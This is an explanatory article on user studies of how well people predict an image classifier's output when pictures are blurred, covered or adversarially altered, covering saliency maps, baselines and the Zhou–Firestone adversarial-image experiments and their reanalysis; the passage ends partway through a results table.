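# How people predict image classifier outputs on occluded or blurred inputs

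## What it means to predict a classifier's output on a hidden or blurred image

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "train", usually with a score for each possible label. People who work with such a model often have to predict its output before they see it, and this gets harder when something hides part of the picture or blurs it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have measured how well people make these predictions. For example, a participant looks at a photograph of a train with a grey square over its front and predicts whether the model will still return "train". The researchers then run the model on the same photograph and compare its output with the prediction.

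Predicting a classifier's output helps people decide when to check it, which is especially useful when fog or a dirty lens obscures the camera's view. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, that involved Tesla's driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either did not detect that glare or airborne matter had impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only just before the crash. NHTSA's letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they needed to step in. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, as Digital Trends reported in *Five years,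 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Driving software does much more than label pictures, so these crashes don't measure how well people predict a classifier, but they do show that a wrong guess about a camera system can be dangerous.

### Labels, confidence and thresholds

A classifier's confidence in a label is the score it gives that label, between 0 and 1. A confidence of 0.9 need not mean that the model is right nine times in ten. Where a picture can have only one label, the model returns the label with the highest score. The scores then usually add up to 1, so if one label's score falls, the combined score of the others rises. Where a picture may show several objects at once, each label has its own score and counts as detected if that score is above a chosen threshold. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler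 and colleagues (2020) used a model of this second type, a VGG16 network (a 2014 design) that they had adapted to recognize twenty kinds of object. Because the network did better on some objects than on others, they set a separate threshold for each, choosing the value that best balanced misses against false alarms on the training pictures.

Predicting a classifier's output is harder than it looks because a threshold turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. Suppose the threshold for "horse" is 0.50. One photograph scores 0.52, and a small patch over a hoof lowers the score to 0.49, so the label disappears. Another photograph scores 0.98, and a patch over the horse's head lowers the score to 0.60. The label stays, even though the score fell more than ten times as far. Somebody who expects the label to survive the loss of a hoof but not the loss of a head would be right about which patch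 lowers the score more, but wrong about both labels. In a model that returns only the highest-scoring label, the output changes when another label's score overtakes the leader's.

### Covering and blurring

Occlusion means hiding part of an image. In an ordinary photograph, the occluder is a real object, such as a lamp post in front of a bus. In experiments, it is usually a patch of uniform colour. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a 90 by 90 pixel square filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid.

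Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, either across the whole image or in one region. Take, for example, a row of six pixels, three black (0) and three white (1), where blurring replaces each pixel with the plain average of itself and the pixels on either side. At each end of the row, a copy of the end pixel replaces the missing neighbour. For comparison, the table also shows the same row with a patch of average colour over its two middle pixels.

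| Row | Pixel values | Largest step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle two covered | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 | 1/2 |

Blur has turned a sharp edge into a ramp, but the change from black to white is in the same place and the row's total brightness is the same. The patch removes whatever was beneath it, so the covered row would look the same if the two hidden pixels had been white and then black. It leaves every other pixel unchanged and adds two borders. Over an even stretch of sky, though, a patch of average colour changes almost nothing. Real blurring software usually averages over a wider neighbourhood and gives nearer pixels more weight. The wider the blur, the more detail it removes, fine before coarse.

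### What researchers ask

Studies have put three questions to people:

1. Will the label change when part of the picture is blurred or covered?
2. Of two copies of a picture, each with a patch in a different place, which keeps the higher score?
3. Will the model recognise the object at all?

Participants who must say whether the label will change, as in the study of blurred photographs by Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, need some idea of how near the score was to the threshold. Comparing two copies removes that difficulty, since only the order of the two scores matters. Zimmermann and colleagues made their pairs by trying the patch in every possible position on a picture, running the network on each copy, and keeping the copies with the strongest and weakest responses. Participants, most of whom were recruited online, then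 picked the copy that the machine "favoured". The researchers measured the response of a single unit inside an InceptionV1 network, another design from 2014, and not the score of a finished label, so the results bear on labels only indirectly. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a follow-up with 191 participants, in which the difficulty of the comparison depended heavily on where the patches fell, because one way of placing the patch often put it on the background and made the choice trivial.

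Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 participants to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in ordinary test photographs, without added patches or blur. Participants saw twelve similar pictures beside each photograph: six in which the network had found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported the animal when it wasn't there.

Predicting a classifier's output on a hidden or blurred image is a forward simulation, a test in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) named this test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* and specified that the person must reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output". They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which the person is given the input and output and must find a change that would produce a different output.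 In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) made the change themselves and asked people to predict the model's output for the altered input, because these predictions are easier to collect in large numbers than changes that people devise. The original form of counterfactual simulation is still in use, for example in *Rules or Weights?* (2026), where users edit a value until the prediction flips. Studies of covered and blurred images either follow Hase and Bansal or, like Zimmermann and colleagues, ask people to choose between two ready-made changes.

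In Hase and Bansal's version of counterfactual simulation, participants see the model's output on the original input before predicting its output on an altered one. With a blurred photo of a train, for example, they would already know whether the model recognised the train in the clear photo. But they could not tell from the label alone whether the model's confidence was 0.98 or 0.52, which may determine whether blurring changes the label.

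### Predicting the model and naming the object

Most people can do well at predicting a classifier's output for a picture of a horse by answering "horse". If the classifier is right on 95% of the pictures, someone who names every animal correctly will match its output 95% of the time without thinking about the classifier. That score measures the person's ability to recognize animals rather than their understanding of the classifier. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore call the participant a "meta-predictor", someone who predicts the classifier's predictions. If f(x) is the classifier's output for picture x and ψ(x) is the person's prediction of it, the score is the share of pictures on which ψ(x) = f(x). The score doesn't use the true label, which the researchers also left out of the training material.

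Any such score should be compared with a baseline. One baseline is chance, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 0.1% with a thousand. The base rate, the score from always giving the most common answer, is often a better one. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The model answered questions about images, so it was not a plain classifier. Untrained participants were right 62.66% of the time, about 13 points above chance but less than five points above the 58.29% they would have scored by always predicting "correct".

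The same researchers also asked people to predict the model's exact answer from a thousand possible ones. Untrained participants were right 21.27% of the time. This was better than the 13.4% they would have scored by always guessing the model's most frequent answer, "no", but well below the 31.43% they would have scored by guessing its most frequent answer to each question. How well they did therefore depends on the baseline, and the higher one assumes some knowledge of how the model tends to answer.

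The usual remedy is to balance the test. Hase and Bansal, who used text and tables, included equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and chose alterations that left the output unchanged half the time. Colin and colleagues did something similar with photographs. In one experiment they used kit foxes and red foxes, because a ResNet50 network confused the two often enough for them to show as many errors as successes. In another, on the leaves of two plant families, they did not control for prior knowledge, reasonably judging that lay participants could not name the families.

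A little algebra shows what balancing achieves. Take a task with two labels, and a person who simply names the object. Let *a* be the share of pictures that the model labels correctly, *c* the person's accuracy on those pictures, and *w* the person's accuracy on the pictures that the model gets wrong. The person matches the model when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

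When *a* is one half, the agreement becomes 1/2 + (*c* − *w*)/2. If the person is equally good on both sets of pictures, the agreement is 50% no matter how well they recognize the objects. But if the pictures the model gets wrong are also harder for people, recognizing the objects gives some advantage. A person who correctly names 95% of the pictures the model gets right and 75% of those it gets wrong would match the model 60% of the time without knowing anything about it. One would expect this with covered and blurred pictures, since a heavy enough blur makes objects unrecognizable to everyone. A score somewhat above 50% on a balanced test is therefore weaker evidence of insight into the model than it seems.

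Balancing also makes a person's test score a poor predictor of how often they would be right in daily use, because a model that errs on one picture in twenty in daily use errs on half the pictures in the test. Individual scores are also noisy. On a test of fourteen pictures, as used by Alqaraawi and colleagues, a person who guesses by tossing a coin will get between five and nine right about four times in five. Only averages over many participants can provide strong evidence.

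### Saliency maps

Many of these studies test an aid rather than people's unaided judgement. The most common aid is the saliency map, a heat map over an image that shows which pixels or regions some method rates as important to the model's output. In one example from Alqaraawi and colleagues, the network correctly labelled a photograph "train", and the map highlighted the rails below the train. In another, the network wrongly labelled a photograph "train", and the map highlighted lines that looked like rails. A viewer might conclude that rails strongly influence the label, and predict accordingly. Colin and colleagues point out that a map cannot show which property of a highlighted region matters, such as whether an ear is important because it is pointed or because it is narrow.

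A map can also reveal the answer if it stays on the screen during the test, so Colin and colleagues showed maps only while people were learning. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did the same in a forward simulation study with heat maps over plots of values over time. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, with tasks that ranged from predicting a model's output to classifying the picture oneself. Of the 47 that compared people with and without maps, 55% found a positive effect in at least one comparison, 30% found a negative effect and 70% found no effect. These figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes.

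## The rules people say they use

Accuracy scores do not show how people arrive at their predictions. In their 2023 study of blurred photographs, Im and colleagues asked participants to explain their predictions in writing and published every answer. Participants described informal rules about what must be visible for a classifier to recognize an image, but they disagreed a good deal.

### The blurring task

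Participants learned that a company wanted to know how its model would behave when bad weather or a worn camera blurred the picture. The model had to report whether a photograph contained a bus or a train. The researchers took a pretrained ResNet18, a small network designed in 2015, and trained it further on 3,000 photographs, about half of them with a bus or train. They used a photograph of a bus or train only if the vehicle took up at least 30% of both the picture's width and its height, so that people could see it clearly.

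Each question showed one photograph twice, once clear and once with a blurred rectangle. The rectangle was 60% as wide and 60% as high as the picture, so it covered 36% of the area, and it was placed at random. Participants saw the model's answer for the clear copy, "present" or "absent", and had to say whether the answer would change for the blurred one. They had 32 example pairs to learn from, with both answers given, and 12 questions. In both sets, half the pictures contained a bus or train, and half of the rest contained another vehicle, such as a car.

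Im and colleagues recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and excluded one who misunderstood the directions. Participants with this experience are unusual in the field. Most of the user studies Müller reviewed relied on laypeople, while 5.9% used AI experts and 7.4% used people with a technical background.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to seven groups. One group saw no saliency maps. Each of the other six saw one of three kinds of map, either on the solved pairs only or on the questions as well. Two of the kinds came from standard methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel and averages the result over many noisy copies of the picture, while GradCAM uses a late layer of the network and produces broader patches.

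The third kind was artificial. The researchers called it the "oracle" and drew it by two rules:

1. If the model reports a bus or train, highlight a vehicle in the picture, preferably a bus or train. If there is no vehicle, highlight a rectangle.
2. If the model reports nothing, scatter the highlights at random.

The oracle was meant to teach people that a detection can disappear when blur hides most of the object, and that "absent" stays "absent" wherever the blur falls. Participants in other groups arrived at both ideas without it. The oracle did not give every answer, since participants still had to judge how much blur would make a detection disappear.

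| Saliency map | Shown on | People | Accuracy (95% interval) | *p*, compared with no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 56.9% ± 11.5 | – |
| SmoothGrad | Solved pairs | 5 | 65.3% ± 12.3 | 0.459 |
| GradCAM | Solved pairs | 7 | 63.1% ± 10.4 | 0.438 |
| Oracle | Solved pairs | 6 | 54.2% ± 11.6 | 0.740 |
| SmoothGrad | Solved pairs and questions | 6 | 63.3% ± 11.2 | 0.398 |
| GradCAM | Solved pairs and questions | 6 | 58.3% ± 11.5 | 0.867 |
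| Oracle | Solved pairs and questions | 6 | 68.1% ± 10.8 | 0.171 |

The group sizes in the table are counts of the published answers. They suggest that the two SmoothGrad accuracies may have been swapped, because five people answering 12 questions each can have a combined score of 63.3% but not 65.3%, and the reverse is true for six people. The two figures are so close that a swap would make no important difference.

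No group differed significantly from the group without maps. With six comparisons, the researchers required a *p*-value below 0.0083, and the lowest was 0.171. But the groups were small. By a rough calculation, a group of six would have needed a true accuracy about 25 points higher than the unaided group's for an 80% chance of a significant result. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that maps turn poor predictors into excellent ones, but they don't rule out a gain of ten points, which would matter in practice.

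Accuracy was also low in absolute terms. Overall, the 42 participants answered about 61% of the questions correctly, and in three of the seven groups, including the one without maps, the interval for accuracy includes 50%. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if all the answers in a group were independent. Answers from the same person usually aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

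In a second task, the same people chose which of two models was more likely to label a picture correctly. One model was the bus and train detector. The other had learned from mislabelled pictures, with cars, vans and trucks in place of buses and trains. The oracle map encoded the right answer to each question in this task, but people who saw it scored only 75.6%, against 67.8% for people without maps. The poor results with the blurred pictures may therefore have arisen because people hadn't worked out how to read the oracle map, rather than because it held too little information.

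### What participants wrote

After the questions, participants explained how they thought the model decided and what they had based their own answers on. Im and colleagues counted a few themes in these explanations but did not sort them into rules or score each rule, so the grouping and names in the table are not theirs. Many participants used more than one rule.

| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Key-part rule | If the telling part of the object is hidden, the model will miss it. |
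| Coverage rule | If most of the object is hidden, the model will miss it. |
| Shape rule | If something with the right outline is still visible, the model will report the object. |
| Edge rule | If sharp edges, corners and borders survive, the output will survive. |
| Context | If tracks, signs or a station are still visible, the model may still report the object. |
| Similar-example rule | The model will do what it did on the most similar image I have seen. |
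| No-new-detections rule | Hiding or blurring never makes the model report an object it had not reported before. |

**Key parts.** Participants were all describing the same network, and they agreed that some part of the vehicle mattered most, but they disagreed about which part. One participant without maps wrote that the answer often switched when "the front/middle of the train was covered". One participant with GradCAM maps thought the model looked at the front and "neglects sides", while another thought it was "mainly detecting sides of vehicles". Others named windows or wheels. A participant with SmoothGrad maps thought the model "struggles if there is only the front of the train" and does better when the tail is visible.

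Participants who had a map beside each question often used it to decide which part of the image mattered. One described the rule as "if the important part is blurred it predicts absent". Comparing the map's bright region with the blurred region is easier than making a judgement about trains, but it works only if the map is right and the person reads it correctly. One participant with SmoothGrad maps came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the model "still can tell" when the blur covers the brightest pixels.

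**Coverage.** Many participants expected the detection to vanish when the blur covered enough of the vehicle, but their limits varied widely, and some measured the blur against the whole picture or the highlighted region instead. Several said the blur had to hide "most" of the vehicle. Another thought the model failed when "at least a third of the picture is blurred", a condition every pair met because the rectangle always covered 36% of the picture. A participant with the oracle map expected this only when the blur covered "about 90% of the yellow highlight".

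A participant without maps gave the most careful version, after comparing the solved pairs in which the detection vanished with those in which it survived. They thought the model could still find a train if the blur left a "sliver" of it sharp, but might fail if the blur cut through "an entire section from top to bottom". On this account, two blurs that hide the same share of a train can have different effects, because the result depends on where the remaining pieces are.

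**Shape.** Other participants thought that the model looked for a simple outline. One described it as "horizontal long-ish rectangles" and expected "present" as long as the blur left such a rectangle more or less intact. Another looked for "vehicle-shaped rectangles" and answered "present" whenever one remained. This rule also explains the model's mistakes, because a car or a large truck has roughly the same outline as a bus. One participant noted that blur can therefore correct the model, since hiding a car that it has mistaken for a bus may remove the false detection.

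**Edges.** The edge rule concerns sharpness, which blur removes even where the outline remains recognisable. One participant wrote that the model looks for "points of definition or sharp change (corners, borders, etc)" and said the idea came from the SmoothGrad map. Another listed headlights and roof shapes among the contours that mattered, and worried that a smudged lens would alter them. Nearly all the clear statements of this rule came from people who had seen SmoothGrad maps, and none came from the group without maps. SmoothGrad maps often light up along outlines, so these participants may have been describing the map as much as the model.

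A few people also considered the context around the vehicle. One participant with GradCAM maps thought the model relied on "contextual details such as road signs and train tracks". Another, with the oracle map, checked whether railway tracks or part of a station had stayed sharp. A third suspected that tracks influenced the model and pointed out that it might predict a train when the tracks were empty. If context matters this much, the model may give the same answer even when the train is completely hidden.

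Participants also said the model did badly for reasons unrelated to blur: when a train's colour was close to the background's, when the train was far away or at an unusual angle, or when the camera was inside it. These remarks may help in predicting the effect of blur, since a little blur is enough to remove a weak detection. The solved pairs apparently did not show the model's confidence, which participants had seen in the other task, so they had to infer from the picture how strong a detection was.

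The rules often disagree. Suppose a train seen from the side runs across the whole picture, with its front at the right, and the rectangle blurs the right-hand 60% of it. Someone who thinks the model relies on the front of the train predicts "absent". Someone who thinks the model fails when more than half the train is covered also predicts "absent", but someone who sets that limit at 90% predicts "present". The shape, edge and context rules all favour "present" too, because the remaining coaches still form a long rectangular shape with sharp edges and there are tracks beneath them. Whatever the model does, one of the rules will seem to explain it afterwards, so people can study 32 solved pairs and feel that they understand the model without being able to predict its outputs.

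### What a random rectangle can teach

Participants could only learn from the blurs they saw, and random placement did not spread the blur evenly over the picture. Suppose that the rectangle always lay wholly inside the picture, which fits the researchers' description of its size. Measure across the picture from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The rectangle is 0.6 wide, so its left edge, *L*, can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. It blurs a point at position *x* when

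*L* ≤ *x* ≤ *L* + 0.6

If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, this is true for every possible *L*. If *x* is 0.1, it is true only when *L* is 0.1 or less, which happens a quarter of the time. The same applies vertically, and the overall probability is the product of the two.

| Point in the picture | Chance that the blur covers it |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in the central 20% by 20% | 100% |
| 20% in from one side, halfway up | 50% |
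| 10% in from one side, halfway up | 25% |
| 20% in from two sides | 25% |
| 10% in from two sides | 6.25% |

The centre of the picture was blurred in every pair, whether or not the detection survived. No pair had a sharp centre and blurred surroundings, so participants could not have learned from the examples whether blurring the centre makes a difference. This matters for the remarks about "the middle", because people usually point the camera at a vehicle when they photograph it, which puts the middle of a train roughly in the middle of the picture. Participants could have learned something from trains that stood to one side. A participant who saw several detections vanish when the middle of the train was blurred had some reason to suspect the middle. The detections that survived with the same part blurred were evidence against this, but they are easier to overlook.

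The fixed size of the rectangle causes a similar problem for the coverage rule. If the vehicle is also treated as a rectangle, one that fills the whole picture always loses exactly 36% of its area. A centred vehicle that fills 60% of the width and 60% of the height loses between 44% and 100%, or 69% on average, and it loses more than half in about 97% of blur positions. So when the blur hid most of a vehicle, the vehicle was usually smaller, and someone who saw the model miss it would have had trouble telling whether the cause was the hidden area or the small size. One participant without maps combined the two, writing that the model went by "how much of the screen the vehicle takes up" and that the blur could make a vehicle look smaller.

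Better examples would vary one thing at a time. The same train could appear with its front blurred, then its middle, then its tail, with the blurred area the same size each time. To find out which rules work, researchers would also have to score each rule on the same trials as the participants, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for patches of uniform colour.

### When "absent" stays "absent"

The no-new-detections rule was the simplest pattern in the examples. One participant without maps said the model "never goes from labeling an image from 'Absent' to 'Present'". Five of the six people without maps (83.3%) mentioned the pattern, compared with three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps (12.5%) and four of the 12 with the oracle map (33.3%). The groups are small, but if maps made no difference to what people mention, a gap as large as the one between the no-map group and the SmoothGrad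 or GradCAM group would appear in only about one in 500 studies of this size.

Im and colleagues take this as some evidence that explanations can make people miss simple patterns. That is plausible, because a map draws attention to the details of one picture, and the pattern appears only when people compare many. But people with maps may instead have noticed the pattern and not written it down. The researchers had asked participants which parts of "the images/explanations" had contributed to their answers, and people with maps had more to say about those. The accuracy figures fit this second reading at least as well. If people with real maps had missed a useful rule, they would probably have done worse than people without maps, but they did slightly better.

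How useful was the rule? Suppose that *a* of the 12 questions start as "absent", that none of these changes, and that a participant who knows the rule gets them all right and tosses a coin for the rest. The expected score is

(*a* + (12 − *a*)/2) / 12 = 1/2 + *a*/24

Six of the 12 pictures contained no bus or train. If the model labelled every clear picture correctly, *a* is 6 and the expected score is 75%. The group in which five of six people stated the rule scored 56.9%, with an interval reaching only 68.4%. If the sixth person guessed throughout, the expected score would still be 70.8%.

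False alarms are a likely part of the explanation. The rule depends on the model's answer, not on what the picture shows, and three of the six pictures without a bus or train contained some other vehicle. Several participants noticed that the model mistook cars for buses or trains. If it did so on all three of these pictures and missed no real bus or train, *a* falls to 3 and the expected score to 62.5%, or 60.4% with one person guessing. Both figures are well inside the interval. Im and colleagues do not report *a*, so this is a conjecture.

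Participants may also have done worse than chance on the pictures that started as "present". If *a* is 6 and they answered every "absent" question correctly, they would have been right on only about 14% of the others. That is far too low for guessing, so they would have had to share a rule that was usually wrong, such as expecting detections to vanish when nearly all survived. One participant did call the model "surprisingly resilient to blurring". If *a* is 3, the figure is about 43%, which is close to guessing and doesn't require a shared wrong rule.

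The rule may also have failed on a question or two. If 16 of the solved pairs started as "absent" and none changed, the true rate of new detections could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. One new detection among the 12 questions would lower the score of someone who always followed the rule by about eight percentage points. One participant with SmoothGrad maps had doubts of this kind, and asked whether blurring out the wrong features "could potentially help" the model. Some people may also have understood the task late. A participant in one of the oracle groups said it had taken "quite a while to realize what the exercise was asking".

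Without knowing how many detections survived, one also cannot tell whether the participants' reasoning helped them. If the rule held, somebody who answered "no change" to every question would be right on all the "absent" questions and on every detection that survived. With *a* at 6, this person would score 50% if no detections survived and 75% if half did.

### Matching to similar pictures

Some participants searched the solved pairs for a picture like the one in the question instead of looking for a general rule. Of those who saw maps only on the solved pairs, 38.9% (seven of 18) mentioned doing this, compared with 5.55% (one of 18) of those who also saw maps on the questions. In the second group, 16.7% described only reading the map, which nobody did in the first. People seem to have used whatever was most directly in front of them, reading the map when the question had one instead of remembering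 the solved pairs.

Matching is hard with blurred pictures because a good match needs a similar vehicle at a similar size, with the blur in a similar place. Only 16 of the solved pairs contained a bus or train. Matching also depends on whether the model gives similar outputs for pictures that look alike to a person.

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, tested what happens when the matches come from the model. They asked 149 people recruited online to predict whether a classifier would label photographs, none of them covered or blurred, as related to baseball. The classifier used a network to turn each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, then sorted the lists with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Participants worked through three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each prediction. In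 the second and third blocks, some participants also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours, the photographs whose lists were most similar to its own after the researchers had compressed the lists into a two-dimensional map.

In the last block, people who saw the neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for people who did not. They did best when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier was about to choose, and worse when few did. This is good evidence that similar examples help, but they only raised people's scores to about the level of a simple baseline. The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the classifier was right on 14 of every 20, so a person who always expected it to be right would have scored 14.

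Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at judging for themselves whether a picture was about baseball. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% in the second, while the other participants stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures somewhat as the classifier did.

The participants wrote about 8,000 comments, which the researchers coded with 46 tags. Some of the ideas also appeared in the bus and train study. One of the better performers started with a key-part rule about bats and gloves, but dropped it after finding that "the field and players uniform seemed to be more critical". Weaker performers struggled to find any pattern. Most participants were new to image classifiers, so people can think of key parts and context without training in machine learning.

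### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the blurring task with a newer classifier. The closest later test is in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used YOLOv5s, a 2020 model that finds vehicles in street scenes and draws a box around each. The 68 participants, all recruited at a university, saw a vehicle the model had detected, then a copy with a block of random coloured noise over part of it, and judged whether the output would change. They answered these questions before and after studying the model's hits, misses and false alarms on other pictures. Half of them also saw saliency maps.

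Participants' accuracy improved after this training (*p* = 0.009), by about as much without maps as with them. This agrees with what Im and colleagues found about saliency maps, and the groups were larger. Qi and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies of image classifiers, in which maps had helped people. Their study also shows that people learn at least a little from seeing a model's outputs. The blurring task could not show this because Im and colleagues did not test people before showing them the solved pairs.

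However, the two tasks call for different rules. Each noise block was a quarter as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the vehicle, so it covered only 5% of the box. A rule about hiding most of the vehicle would never apply, and participants had to judge which small part mattered. Because every question began with a correct detection, the no-new-detections rule could not earn participants any points.

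More recent work has moved further from the blurring task. *VITAL* (2025) includes a survey on whether people can better predict how occlusion affects parts of a network after seeing pictures of what those parts respond to. In *VisionLogic* (2025), people studied explanations and then predicted a model's output on new images, with no before-and-after comparison. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to language models, using explanations the models wrote themselves. Most of the evidence on what people say about blurred pictures therefore still comes from 42 participants and one small network that performed poorly on cars.

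## The view that people can anticipate the machine from the picture

Participants in the blurring task were right only about 61% of the time, but the psychologist Chaz Firestone of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues argue that ordinary people can often tell from a picture how a classifier will label it, even when the label is wrong. Most of their evidence comes from adversarial images, which are made or altered so that a classifier mislabels them. In *How good are you — and how can we make you better*, an interview for the University of Pennsylvania research centre MindCORE, Firestone gave a practical reason for the work, which is that anyone who starts using a new technology has to learn when it will fail.

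### Guessing the label of a nonsense picture

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments. In seven of them, they told participants about a machine that labels pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess the machine's answers.

Experiment 1 used 48 patterns that AlexNet, a 2012 network, labelled as familiar objects. An evolutionary algorithm had produced them by repeatedly varying images and keeping the most successful variants. One was a golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Participants saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the other 47 patterns, and picked the one they thought the machine had given. Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 185, excluding those who did not finish or clicked through too quickly.

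Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Almost all (98%) did better than chance, and they tended to prefer AlexNet's label on 45 of the 48 patterns. This was surprising because the people who first made patterns like these had described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

Participants might have succeeded just by matching colours, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. So in Experiment 2, Zhou and Firestone had them choose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Agreement was lower, but 91% of participants still picked the machine's first choice more often than chance would predict. They concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" of these images. Other experiments used images that resembled television static, altered handwritten digits, and computer-drawn objects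 whose surface texture misled a network.

Of the experiments, Experiment 6 used the images most like a photograph with a patch on it. They were made with an attack called LaVAN, which can make a network mislabel a photograph by changing about 2% of its pixels to noise, here in the bottom right corner, away from the main object. Inception V3, a 2015 network, labelled a subway train "milk can" and a daisy "jaguar". For each of 22 such photographs, participants chose between the network's label and a random one, with five ordinary pictures illustrating each label. They chose the network's label more often than chance on every photograph, and 87% of participants chose it more often than chance across the whole set. LaVAN's creators had noticed that the noise sometimes looks like a miniature of the object in the false label, so participants may simply have recognised that object.

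### Photographs that nobody altered

In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) moved to ordinary photographs. They used "natural adversarial examples", unmodified pictures that consistently mislead many different classifiers. For example, a classifier might label a bird casting a shadow "sundial" or a straw beach umbrella "broom".

In the first of five experiments, people accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, they also predicted which wrong labels the machines would give. Somebody could do well in the first experiment just by noticing that a picture is unusual, but that would not be enough to predict that a machine would label a beach umbrella a "broom". These four experiments gave people two options at a time. In the fifth, the photographs arrived one by one in a continuous stream, as they might for somebody supervising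 a machine, and people could still anticipate the errors.

This is more useful evidence about covered and blurred pictures than the nonsense patterns, because the photographs are real and the first experiment asked people to predict whether the machine would fail, not only which wrong label it would give. However, these photographs consistently mislead many classifiers, whereas a half-covered train may be a borderline case that one classifier gets right and another gets wrong.

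### Why it might work

Zhou and Firestone argue that an adversarial image often shares visible features with the object in its false label. For example, the pattern that AlexNet labelled "baseball" has crossed red lines like the stitching on a ball. People don't normally call such a pattern a baseball, because they distinguish between looking *like* something and looking as if it *is* that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog. A classifier can't express this distinction, because it must return the label on its list that fits best. A person under the same restriction can use the same red lines to choose a label. Zhou and Firestone add that images made to mislead one network often mislead others too, as one would expect if the features are really in the picture.

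Zhou and Firestone state some of the argument's limits. In one well-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after thousands of tiny changes, some too small to alter what a monitor displays. They doubt that anybody could see a gibbon in it. They expect intuition to work when the noise is visible, when the image misleads more than one system and still does so after changes such as rotation, and when the classifier is about as accurate as a person on ordinary pictures.

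None of this requires people and machines to see the same way. *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019), an independent reanalysis published as a blog post, points out that participants who know the machine has made a mistake look for what could have caused it rather than what they think the picture shows. A person can do this well even with a visual system very different from the machine's, just as a teacher can guess how a pupil arrived at a wrong answer.

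But one of Zhou and Firestone's own results makes it doubtful that participants were reasoning about the machine at all. Two groups saw the 48 patterns with all 48 labels on the screen. One group guessed the machine's label, and the other just answered "What is this?". Both groups agreed with AlexNet on about 10% of the patterns. Trying to think like a machine apparently didn't increase agreement, so the results also fit belief projection, in which people expect the model to classify an image as they would.

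### Above chance and still usually wrong

The 10% figure comes from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), which reanalysed the data. Zhou and Firestone had reported average agreement only for Experiment 1. For the other experiments, they reported the percentages of participants and of images with above-chance agreement. When participants guessed the machine's label from all 48 labels, these were 88% and 79%, which sounds like strong agreement.

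Both descriptions are correct. With 48 labels, a person who guesses blindly will match the network on an average of one pattern in 48, or 2.08%, so anyone who matches it on two patterns and disagrees on the other 46 is above chance. Similarly, if all 161 participants guessed, they would produce an average of between three and four matches per pattern, so a pattern with four matches and 157 disagreements is above chance.

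The 161 participants agreed with the network on an average of just under five of the 48 patterns. Agreement this low can still be above chance for every participant and every pattern. If each participant matched the network on exactly five patterns, and the matches were spread evenly, every pattern would have about 17 matches. All the participants and patterns would then be above chance, but people would still disagree with the network about 90% of the time. Of the 335 people who saw all 48 labels in the two experiments, none agreed with the network on half the patterns.

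Even the 88% needs to be compared with the result expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone counted participants as above chance if they had two or more matches, and added half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if participants were blindfolded, about 26% would get two or more matches by luck and 37% would get exactly one, so this method would put 45% of them above chance. The table shows both ways of measuring agreement for all eight experiments.

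| Task | Options | Chance | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 2 | 50% | 98% | 94% | 74.2% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 2 | 50% | 91% | 71% | 61.6% |
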